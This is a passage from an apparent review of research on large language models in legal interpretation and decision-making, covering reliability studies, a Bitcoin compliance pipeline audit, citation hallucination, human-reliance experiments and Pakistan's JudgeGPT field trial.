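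The researchers compared the probability that each model assigned to "covered" with the share of people who gave that answer. They used R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers account for. GPT-4 reached 0.60 with its best question form and the largest Llama model reached 0.52, while no other model exceeded 0.3. GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of disputes with the most favourable cut-off, which the researchers could set only because they knew people's answers. Answering "covered" every time would have matched the majority in 61% of disputes.

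One of GPT-4's misses involved a sculptor, Belinda, who filled her upstairs bathtub with paint. The tub cracked and the paint ruined her walls. Her policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people agreed, perhaps because paint isn't water.

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, found almost the same figure but drew the opposite conclusion. On questions from decided US cases, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople 78% of the time, and 83% when that majority was clear. Martínez compared this with how often courts agreed with laypeople and concluded that LLMs can track popular understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and can't identify its errors. Martínez's comparison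 is fairer if judges would otherwise rely on their own intuition about ordinary speech, although judges, unlike the software, are accountable for their intuitions.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the Llama models in 2024, so these models are two to three and a half years older than those of late 2026. The researchers mostly chose models with little further training after the initial training on text, because Newsom's argument was about the quantity of text. Their results are therefore strong evidence against that argument but weaker evidence against the chatbots that judges now use. In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5, released in August 2025. With its "reasoning" mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording, but its answers still diverged from people's. Better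 models may give consistent answers and still be poor substitutes for a survey.

### What an answer can be checked against

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) distinguishes a reliability gap from an epistemic gap. The reliability gap is that a model may give different answers to the same question. The epistemic gap is that even a consistent answer is only text, and nobody has shown that it measures how people understand a word. Engineers can work on the reliability gap without any theory of law. Closing the epistemic gap requires something outside the model to check its answers against, and Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein doubt that this exists, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

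Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, quote that sentence and try to answer it with an experiment. They took real contracts, hid a negotiated clause, typically one setting out what would happen if some event occurred, and asked laypeople, practising lawyers and LLMs to predict it from the rest of the document. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. The lawyers were right 59% of the time and the LLMs 88%.

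The models might have memorised these contracts or known what such contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman altered other terms of a deal, the predictions changed to match, which memory alone wouldn't explain. They attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general knowledge of deals. The models were almost always right when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual. That was still better than any group of people did. But a party who bargained for an unusual term has the most to lose if a judge assumes that everyone wants the usual one.

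The experiment checks the software's answers against what the parties actually wrote, so critics who said such a tool could never be scored now have to explain why this test doesn't count. They can reasonably reply that a true gap has no hidden clause to check against. The parties may never have thought about the event, or may have left it open because they couldn't agree. Arbel and Hoffman make an exception for deliberate disagreement, but they expect many terms that parties never drafted to be as predictable as the ones they did. This is plausible for a missing delivery date in a routine sale, but less so for an event that would have made one of the parties abandon the deal.

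Under the proposal, a court would treat a model's prediction only as evidence, which either side could contest. The parties could name a model in advance in a "Choice of Model" clause, so that neither could shop for a helpful one after the dispute begins. Statutes are harder because judges may disagree, as in *Bostock*, about what a model should predict.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should stop asking chatbots directly what a term means. They showed that very small changes to a prompt, which a judge might make without noticing, could reverse the answer. They recommend that judges use an LLM as an opponent, to find considerations they have overlooked. An officer at the consumer regulator could ask for the best case that a dispatch clock does not mislead anyone. If the model replied that the words "for delivery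 tomorrow" appeared beside the clock, she could check. Unstable answers matter less here, because she judges each argument on its merits and doesn't need to know how often the model is right. This use protects her less against arguments that the model leaves out.

### Strict judges and sympathetic ones

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether GPT-4o decides cases as judges do. They gave it an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision. The judges had responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, and instructions to behave more like a human judge had little effect.

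In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5, a newer model than 2024's GPT-4o, on a traffic accident case in which the judge first had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 made the legally correct choice more often than federal judges who had faced the same problem.

It isn't obvious how to score that. In the war crimes appeal, how likeable the defendant seemed had no bearing on the legal question, so any judge swayed by it made a mistake that GPT-4o avoided. At a sentencing hearing, the law often requires the judge to consider the defendant's character and circumstances, so ignoring them would be a mistake. The park rule is harder to score, because turning Tom away follows its words and letting him in follows its purpose.

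The same difficulty affects a larger comparison by Katz and Zamir (2026), in which three LLMs, laypeople and legal professionals made about 50,000 decisions where a rule conflicted with a just result. A researcher who counts departures from the rule as errors will rank the strictest participants first, while one who counts unjust results as errors will rank them last. Either ranking measures ability only if people first agree on how much freedom a decision-maker should have. A legislature may reasonably want a benefits officer to have less freedom than a supreme court, because claimants have to plan around her decisions, so a strict program might suit her job but not the court's.

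Rigid answers are easier to criticise where the law uses a standard. Patel and colleagues asked 26 LLMs and 500 people to give numbers for 25 legal quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, or how long a police traffic stop should last. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the others an ideal one. Each model answered each question 20 times. The models' answers generally fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and occasionally amounted to a fixed rule.

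If people's answers range from 12 to 48 hours and a model always answers 24, its answer is sensible but hides the disagreement. That disagreement is some evidence that the answer depends on the circumstances. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The researchers call these results suggestive. Their test is limited because they told the models to give a number without reasoning and supplied no context, whereas a court asks what was reasonable for a particular landlord with a particular burst pipe.

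An earlier study by Arbel (2025), *The Generative Reasonable Person*, was more encouraging about how models weigh such questions. Economic theories of negligence focus on whether a precaution was worth its cost, while laypeople care more about whether other people normally take it. Like laypeople, the models gave more weight to what other people normally do. This is useful for predicting a jury's decision, but it doesn't settle the old dispute in negligence law over whether courts should define carelessness by common practice.

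### Turning statutes into code

Encoded rules don't change their answers when someone rewords a question, so researchers test for errors at an earlier stage, when a person or a model writes the code. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. Each worked alone with the same record of a real car's speed over an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

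The speeds and limits were both numbers, but the programmers still had to decide whether one second at 51 km/h was an offence and whether a minute at 60 km/h was one offence or sixty.

These programmers had no legal training. In *Encoding Legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had legally trained participants separately encode provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Checking the code for form and convention made the participants' versions considerably more alike. Resolving ambiguous grammar and cross-references between provisions still required legal discussion as well as better programming.

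LLMs can now write the code themselves. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), one LLM-based program drafted short scenarios under articles of the GDPR, each with the relevant facts and a coded rule. Four others scored each draft for realism, form, logic and legal accuracy. The 400 drafts that averaged more than 70 out of 100 went forward. Six people selected 120 clear ones and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert then reviewed them.

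The method worked well where the law lists conditions. In one example, Sofia pays for a fitness app and asks the company to send her data to a competitor. The company refuses and offers PDF summaries instead. The coded rule produced the correct result, that she has a right to the transfer, because the right depends on how the company processes her data and not on whether it cooperates.

The coded rule failed in the case of SteelForm, a manufacturer that hired an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators. The personnel department also wanted to see the workers' anxiety scores and medication. An exception in the law lets health professionals process such information for occupational medicine. The rule applied that exception to the whole programme, which allowed the personnel department to keep the data. The code ran correctly and its conclusion followed from its premises,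 but it did not distinguish the provider from the employer. The automated checks did not catch the error, though a person who knew why the exception exists could see it at once.

In a less clear case, Anna orders an inhaler from an online pharmacy and leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. The software treated the pharmacy as having a "legitimate interest" in sending them anyway, but the human reviewers disagreed. Under the regulation's preamble, direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest, so a lawyer for the pharmacy could defend the software's premise, although other rules might still prohibit the emails. The study can't show how common either kind of failure is. The six reviewers deliberately picked cases with little ambiguity, and no two assessed the same case, so the study didn't measure how often they would have disagreed with each other.

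### A pipeline whose explanations came from the wrong place

All these tests measure whether an answer is right, while *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of a system produced it. The paper audits a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. Statistical models first give risk scores to each transaction and to the wallets, or accounts, linked to it. One LLM gathers evidence, a second program retrieves regulations, and another LLM gives a verdict with citations. An automated check cancels the verdict if the cited clauses don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet that scores at least 0.90, whatever the LLM concluded.

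The researchers divided the credit among components by switching them on and off in every combination and averaging how much each one changed the probability of a flag. Negative credit means that a component made flags less likely on average. The test set contained 80 lawful transactions and 40 "hard cases" with links to suspicious wallets. Only eight of the hard cases were themselves illicit.

| Transactions | Fixed rule | LLM giving the verdict | Citation check |
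|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 lawful | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule received about 94% of the credit for flags. The LLM flagged only lawful transactions, and the check cancelled most of those flags. A number above 0.90 had led to the flag, but an investigator who read the reasons in the file would have thought it came from a careful reading of the regulations.

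The pipeline could also hide failures by the LLM. In the first runs, the researchers had left a setting blank, so the server could cut off long prompts without warning. When they reran the cases with a short limit, the LLM returned no verdict in 70% of them, while the fixed rule kept flagging transactions.

The researchers then tested the LLM alone by changing only the risk score it was given. On real transactions, with the pipeline's prompt, all four models flagged every case at a score of 0.90 and none at 0.10. Relying on the score is reasonable here, because the dataset's features are anonymous numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The researchers therefore wrote additional cases with plain facts. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the pipeline, still followed the score almost every time, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B changed its verdict with the score in only 15% of pairs.

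The Llama models and the two Qwen2.5 models in the audit date from 2024, and a current model would probably read the plain facts even better. A better model would not have changed the main finding, because the fixed rule could flag a case without using the LLM. Whoever designed the pipeline decided to allow this, and an agency that buys such a system should know about it before asking an officer to sign the reasons.

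### Invented citations and irrelevant ones

The pipeline removed any citation that it couldn't match to the regulations it had retrieved, which happened in 37 of 160 assessments (23%). Rates for questions about case law have been higher. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked models verifiable questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 gave false answers at least 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

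Commercial legal research tools use retrieval to reduce hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. The study counted any answer that misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so most of these errors may not be fabricated citations. The models tested were also at least two years behind those of late 2026. The rates show that retrieval helped, but they are a poor guide to how often a current tool invents a case.

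An invented case is also the easiest error to catch, since a search for its name finds nothing. It is harder to catch a real source that doesn't apply. Chaughule and colleagues kept the facts of their written cases but replaced the relevant clauses with irrelevant ones. When no risk score was shown, the small Llama model still flagged 90% of the violating cases, and the large one at least 97%. For many of these verdicts, the models quoted an irrelevant clause word for word as the basis, and every such quotation passed the citation check because the words did appear in the clause.

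A model may also cite a source without using it to reach its conclusion. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested this by altering the authorities given to several models to see whether their answers depended on them. The models discussed authorities more often than their conclusions depended on them, and this was still true of a 70-billion-parameter model and of one trained specifically for legal reasoning. A lawyer who checks that each case exists and says what the model claims has therefore checked the written argument, but not whether the model relied on those cases. That may be enough for a lawyer, since a court will assess the argument and not how it was produced, but an agency that has to tell a claimant why it decided against him needs to know what the conclusion was actually based on.

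### Which failures newer models may remove

Inconsistency is the most promising failure for developers to work on, because they can measure it without agreeing on any right answer. But progress isn't uniform. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2026) reports that when commercial reasoning models were given case summaries and asked who should win, the same model sometimes gave different answers to an identical prompt. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026) reports that reasoning models did worse at classifying legal texts in work on German employment contracts.

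*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested how models respond when a retrieved source conflicts with what they learned in training. Medical models reliably benefited from verified sources, but legal models had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones. Larger models were more likely to follow a false source that looked authoritative. One explanation is that developers train models to follow the material they are given. Lawyers usually want this, but it is dangerous when the material includes an overruled decision.

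When a question has no agreed answer, researchers often ask people to grade the quality of the reasoning, and increasingly ask other LLMs to do so. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, compared human and LLM grades. The three LLM graders included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from 2026, so the results are less likely to be explained by outdated models. The LLM graders' agreement with each other on how comprehensive an analysis was scored 0.41, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their grades correlated only weakly, between 0.16 and 0.33, with the average of three human graders. The quality of a model's reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether it had correctly predicted the court's decision.

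The researchers conclude that LLM graders are consistent with each other rather than with human judgement. But the three human graders scored only 0.09 for agreement among themselves, barely better than chance. Their average grade is therefore an unreliable standard, and some of the weak correlation between LLM and human grades may be noise in the human grades. A newer model can't fix that, because the human graders would first have to agree on what a comprehensive analysis of a human rights case contains.

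## Experiments with people who use the software

Tests of software alone leave out the person who reads the output. To find out what people do with the output, researchers randomly assign some participants to use a tool and others to work without it, then compare their work. Most participants are law students or members of the public.

### How far advice moves a judgement

Researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice. A participant gives a first judgement, sees the advice and then gives a final judgement. The researcher divides the distance she moved by the distance between her first judgement and the advice:

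weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a judge first thinks of 24 months in prison, a program recommends 36, and she settles on 30. She has moved six months out of a possible twelve, so the weight is 0.5. A judge who ignored the program would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. The formula doesn't work for a judge who already agreed with the program, because it would divide by zero.

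A weight of 0.5 is too low if 36 months was the right sentence and too high if 24 was. A group of judges can also average 0.5 without any of them compromising, if half adopt 36 months and the other half stay at 24. Similar offenders will then serve sentences a year apart.

Many legal questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a countdown timer is misleading, so researchers can count how often people change their answers but not measure how far the answers move. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores, cite a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions about reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing a program's predictions. The figure is low partly because participants who already agreed with the program had nothing to change. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop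 process* that participants also knew the program was right only 68% of the time.

People can rely on advice too little as well as too much. In another 2019 experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so disagreeing with it made their predictions worse overall. A real judge might do better because she may know things about a defendant that the program doesn't record, while laboratory participants usually see only the facts the program used. According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen also found that participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk, a difference that an average weight of advice would hide.

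### Faster and better written

Experiments with law students come closer to ordinary legal work. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 students from nine US law schools three complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit. The students answered factual questions about each complaint, then rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. One group worked without AI. The other groups had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, or both. The highlighting came from the summarising model and used darker blue for words that had more influence on its summary.

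Students without AI took about 22 minutes on average, while those with only the highlighting took under 16, or 30% less time. The summary alone saved no time, and students with both aids were slower than those with highlighting alone. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. The experiment was large enough to rule out an accuracy difference of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one.

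The students' views on who should win, which are closer to legal characterisation, didn't change either. That is somewhat reassuring, because the summaries presented allegations as facts. One stated that the defendant had "discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which a court would have to decide. But these students had the whole complaint and no deadline, and a judge with three hours to read a file that needs ten might rely more on that sentence.

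Nielsen and colleagues chose to test only summaries that two lawyers had both judged ready to publish, a standard that 58 of the 100 they sampled met, so the experiment didn't test whether students would notice a bad summary. It ran in early 2022, with a tool older than ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters, which used the tool commercially, supplied it and employed two of the authors, but a Swiss university paid for the study and a contract protected the researchers' independence.

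The first trials with LLMs found larger gains in speed than in quality. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 improved students' answers to simple multiple-choice exam questions but not to complex essay questions. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested students on realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made the students consistently and considerably faster, but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and unevenly.

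Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the comparison with two newer tools. Vincent AI is a legal research tool with retrieval, and OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model from 2024. The 127 participants, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, had six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, in a random arrangement that Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) describes. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives these figures from the working paper:

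| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, in four of the six tasks | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time, in five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Hallucinations in all the work done with the tool | 3 | 11 |

Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. With o1-preview, the legal analysis also improved in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and accuracy clearly improved only when students using o1-preview had to focus on a single document supplied with the task. Clearer memos are useful, but supervisors could no longer treat good writing as a sign of careful research.

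Hallucinations were rare with both tools. If every student finished, the group produced about 250 pieces of work with each tool, so fewer than one in twenty of those done with o1-preview contained a hallucination. An earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students without AI made about as many such mistakes as students with Vincent. These counts cover finished work, after any checking by the students, so they don't show how many hallucinations the students caught.

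### What people carry over from an early answer

Many lawyers worry that a junior who lets software read the cases for her will produce a decent memo without understanding it. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues, including Schwarcz, tested this in autumn 2025 with about 100 Minnesota law students. The students first wrote a memo that drew a legal rule out of a packet of materials, half of them with AI. Then, without AI, all of them answered questions about the materials and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem. Finally, they all used AI to revise the second memo.

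The students who had used AI did better than the other group once they lost access to it, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, their first memos were 50% to 70% better than the other group's, and they kept an advantage when they applied the rule unaided. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says this advantage disappears once the researchers allow for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule, and that they retained that understanding when they no longer had AI.

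The students were told to check the AI's rule against the materials and to ask it about anything unclear. The experiment therefore tested fairly careful use of a good model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a small set of documents. It doesn't show what happens to someone who copies the rule without checking it, or who works this way for five years. Schwarcz considers the effect on long-term skills the greater risk.

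In the final revision, students with weak memos improved them, while some of those with strong memos made them worse. Schwarcz speculates that these students were tired after nearly three hours and, with about 20 minutes left, accepted changes that made their wording less precise. Chance may also have contributed, because a student whose memo earned an unusually high mark would tend to get a lower one next time even without AI. Nobody revised without AI, so it is hard to separate the two explanations.

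Seeing the software's answer early can do harm if that answer is wrong. In a study of drug prescribing that Agudo and colleagues cite, errors rose by 56.9% when a system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. Their own first experiment tested whether it helps to judge before seeing the software's assessment. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

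Half the participants saw the AI's rating first and could confirm or change it. They then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. The other half gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Everyone could choose high, medium or low.

| Participants who were correct | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, in the case where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
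| Own judgements, in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Decision with the AI's wrong rating on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its rating were initially far more likely to be right. Much of that advantage disappeared once they saw the rating, and the remaining difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 gave the right answer, but only 32 still did after seeing the AI's wrong rating.

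Ten of the 74 people fully accepted the AI's answer, and another 32 chose "medium". If the three levels are evenly spaced, someone who moves from low to medium because the AI rated guilt as high has given its advice a weight of 0.5. An auditor who counted only full agreement would have found ten people affected by the error and missed the other 32, who accounted for most of its effect.

In Agudo and colleagues' second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three, and the researchers removed the ambiguous witness statements to make the right verdict obvious. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had already seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for people who hadn't. Their average was still on the right side of the scale, but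 the AI's error had influenced them in cases they could easily have decided alone.

These results are compatible with the Minnesota trial. People carry an early answer into their later work, and whether this helps them depends mainly on whether the answer was right. Agudo and colleagues also found that participants did much better on cases where they had seen the AI's correct ratings. Their paper reviews two earlier experiments that also favoured judging before seeing the advice. In one, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. In the other, people replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and judging first reduced their reliance on wrong advice but didn't eliminate it.

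### Scores that change what people give weight to

A correct risk score can also distort a decision. Whether to release a defendant before trial depends on both the risk of a new offence and the harm jail would do to someone who has not been convicted. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen found that showing people a risk score changed how much weight they gave to risk relative to other aims.

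Weight of advice wouldn't reveal this change, because it measures how far someone's estimate moves towards the program's. Suppose an officer at the consumer regulator already thinks there is a 30% chance that the lamp shop will ignore a warning, and the software then displays 30%. Her estimate stays the same, but seeing the number may make her think more about disobedience and less about whether a small trader deserves a chance to put things right. Nobody at the regulator decided that disobedience should count for more. An experiment can detect this effect by comparing the decisions of people who give the same estimate of the risk, only some of whom have seen a score.

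### Whether people think a reviewed decision is fair

People generally consider decisions by machines less fair than decisions by human judges. Benjamin Chen and colleagues tested whether adding a human reviewer changes this in two experiments with 7,651 participants (abstract in HKU Law's *Benjamin Chen et al on Mitigating the Judicial Human–AI Fairness Gap*, 2026). The participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say.

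The reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness, even when she barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. Lord Sumption predicted that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine, but this may no longer hold once an agency adds a nominal reviewer.

Perceived fairness doesn't show that the review works. The participants were evaluating a procedure, so their approval doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer would catch. An agency could satisfy the public with an officer who approves everything. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", and it gives some support to Green's argument that ineffective oversight can make a bad program acceptable. An agency also can't rely on public complaints to learn when its reviewers have stopped paying attention.

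### Students, laypeople and short tasks

It isn't clear how well these results apply to working judges and officials. Agudo and colleagues defend using laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but Nielsen and colleagues cite two studies in which law students and judges behaved differently. They point out that those studies asked for a final judgement on a case, whereas their own students mostly had to find information. If that explains the difference, the results on reading speed are more likely to carry over to professionals than the results on guilt and innocence.

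Laboratory cases are also tidier than real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants usually receive only relevant facts in a consistent format, while a judge has to pick out the relevant facts from police reports, statements and the defendant's manner in court. They find little evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and the first field trial with sitting judges found no significant change in the judges' error rates. But these findings concern short numerical scores, and a judge who is used to discounting a number may respond differently to several well-argued paragraphs from an LLM.

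The stakes were also low. Nielsen and colleagues paid every student $20 regardless of performance. The Minnesota trial rewarded good work, but no client could lose a case because of the trial. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but they might also make an official follow the software, since a mistake would be easier to defend if the software had made it too.

The frequency of errors may matter more than any of this. The fictitious system used by Agudo and colleagues was wrong in a third of cases, and no participant judged more than nine cases. An officer whose software is wrong once in 50 flags might approve dozens before she encounters a mistake, and by then she may have stopped checking. An experiment would have to last for days to measure this effect.

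### Designing the review

These experiments give some support to having the officer judge before she sees the software's score, but the agency has to protect her first answer after recording it. If she can revise it once she sees the score, she may drift towards the score as Agudo and colleagues' participants did. The agency could instead lock her answer and send any disagreement to a colleague. Suppose the officer is right about 70% of pages on her own, the software is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 pages, the colleague would have to read only the 34 on which they disagree, which would include seven of the software's ten mistakes. In practice the colleague would probably find fewer, because the officer and the software may both get a confusing page wrong.

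This arrangement gives up much of the time that the software saves, so it makes more sense for characterisation than for sorting screenshots. Besides hiding the score, the agency would have to mix in some pages that the software hadn't flagged. Otherwise, the officer would know before opening any page that the software had flagged it.

Showing people the source material also looks promising. Highlighting helped students work through the complaint itself, while the one-sentence summary saved them nothing. Work done with Vincent, which retrieves sources, contained fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, although the two tools differed in other ways. Explanations of a score may be less useful. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges, participants made a release decision using a risk score, saw hypothetical scenarios about the same defendant,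 and decided again. The title suggests that at least one participant saw no reason to change a decision because of something that hadn't happened. That objection is reasonable, since a judge has to decide the actual case.

Agencies could also require reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for overriding it. None of these experiments tested this, but the design of the screens suggests why it might help. Agudo and colleagues modelled their screen on a program used in Catalan prisons. Participants could confirm a rating with one click, but to change it they had to choose a new one. If an agency also required a written explanation for every change, agreeing would be the easiest choice for a tired officer. Requiring an explanation either way removes that advantage, although officers may soon start pasting in a stock phrase. The agency could make this harder by asking for a fact that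 the software's output doesn't contain. For the lamp shop's clock, the officer might have to write down what happens to the price when the clock reaches zero.

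## Field trials and records of systems in use

Judges in working courts, unlike students in an experiment, may have access to a program for months while other cases wait, and they can stop using it if it wastes their time. Researchers can sometimes randomise who gets the software in courts too, but they usually have to measure the results from existing court records, which track closed cases much more reliably than whether anyone interpreted the law correctly.

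### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report what they call the first large-scale field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. It took place in Pakistan's trial courts, which had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales.

The researchers and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieves passages from 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. For each question it finds the ten best keyword matches and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The 1,559 judges who took part came from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. All of them had volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned them to three arms:

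| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT and check its answers |
| 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | The same general course |

The first arm is so large because many judges wanted the tool and its training, and the academy asked the researchers to assign more judges to that arm. Its course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments and repeated warnings about invented citations.

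Access alone led to little use. After 40 weeks, judges with the targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with access and the general course had sent fewer than 50. Monthly users peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. Some judges may have moved to other tools, since 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said in the follow-up survey that they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever else judges were using, rather than with no AI.

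Districts with more trained JudgeGPT users closed more cases. In the median district, about 20% of judges had both the tool and the targeted training, and the estimated increase is 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The judges didn't report working longer hours.

### Why the trial counts cases by district

Pakistan's Law and Justice Commission publishes the number of closed cases for each district but not for each judge, so the researchers couldn't compare judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who didn't. They calculated the share of each district's judges who had the tool and the targeted training, and tested whether closures rose more where that share was higher. They estimate that raising the share from zero to 100% would add 9,239 closed cases a year.

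The latest yearbook covered 2024, so the calculation includes only the first 487 judges, who trained that spring. The other two arms didn't start until February 2025. The result for closed cases therefore doesn't come from comparing the three arms and can't show whether access without training would have worked as well. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training, which is true of how much judges used the tool, but nobody has yet been able to observe it for closed cases.

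Counting by district also gives up some of the protection of randomisation. The trial randomly assigned volunteers to the first group, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district wasn't random. A district with unusually keen judges would tend to have a higher share, and it might have closed more cases anyway. Mehmood and colleagues checked that districts with high and low shares looked similar before the trial, which reduces this concern. But in 2024 courts across the country closed 4.96 million cases, 50% more than in 2023, and closures of criminal cases rose by more than 80%. If whatever caused that surge was stronger in districts with more JudgeGPT users, the estimate of the software's effect would include some of the surge.

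The size of the effect is also hard to explain. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's total by 6.3%, each of them must have closed about a third more cases, or roughly 38 more a month. Yet between March and August 2024, when few judges outside the first group had access to JudgeGPT, the logs show only about 27 prompts a month for each account. Perhaps judges reused one good draft for dozens of similar orders, or the course taught them habits that saved time without the tool. The estimate may also be too high. One of the paper's tables lists a maximum of 48 for the "share" of treated judges, although a share can't exceed one, and the paper doesn't explain this. If the calculation included values like that, a few districts could have largely determined the result. An alternative calculation, based on the number of trained judges instead of their share, also found an increase, though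 a less certain one. The evidence that JudgeGPT and the training helped judges close more cases seems stronger than the evidence that the increase was as large as 6.3%.

### Appeals and the quality of the text

The number of closed cases doesn't show whether judges applied the law correctly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals, which followed about 19 of every 1,000 closed cases. At typical exposure to JudgeGPT, the appeal rate fell by less than 1% in relative terms. This small fall is uncertain, because chance alone would produce an effect at least as large about one time in twelve.

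Appeals didn't rise, which is reassuring because hurried decisions might have provoked more of them. But an appeal shows only that a losing party objected and could afford to continue. A tenant who loses her home because a judge misread a statute may not know about the mistake, and a clear, confident judgment might discourage her from asking a lawyer. The appeals in these records also went to other judges within the same district courts, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear.

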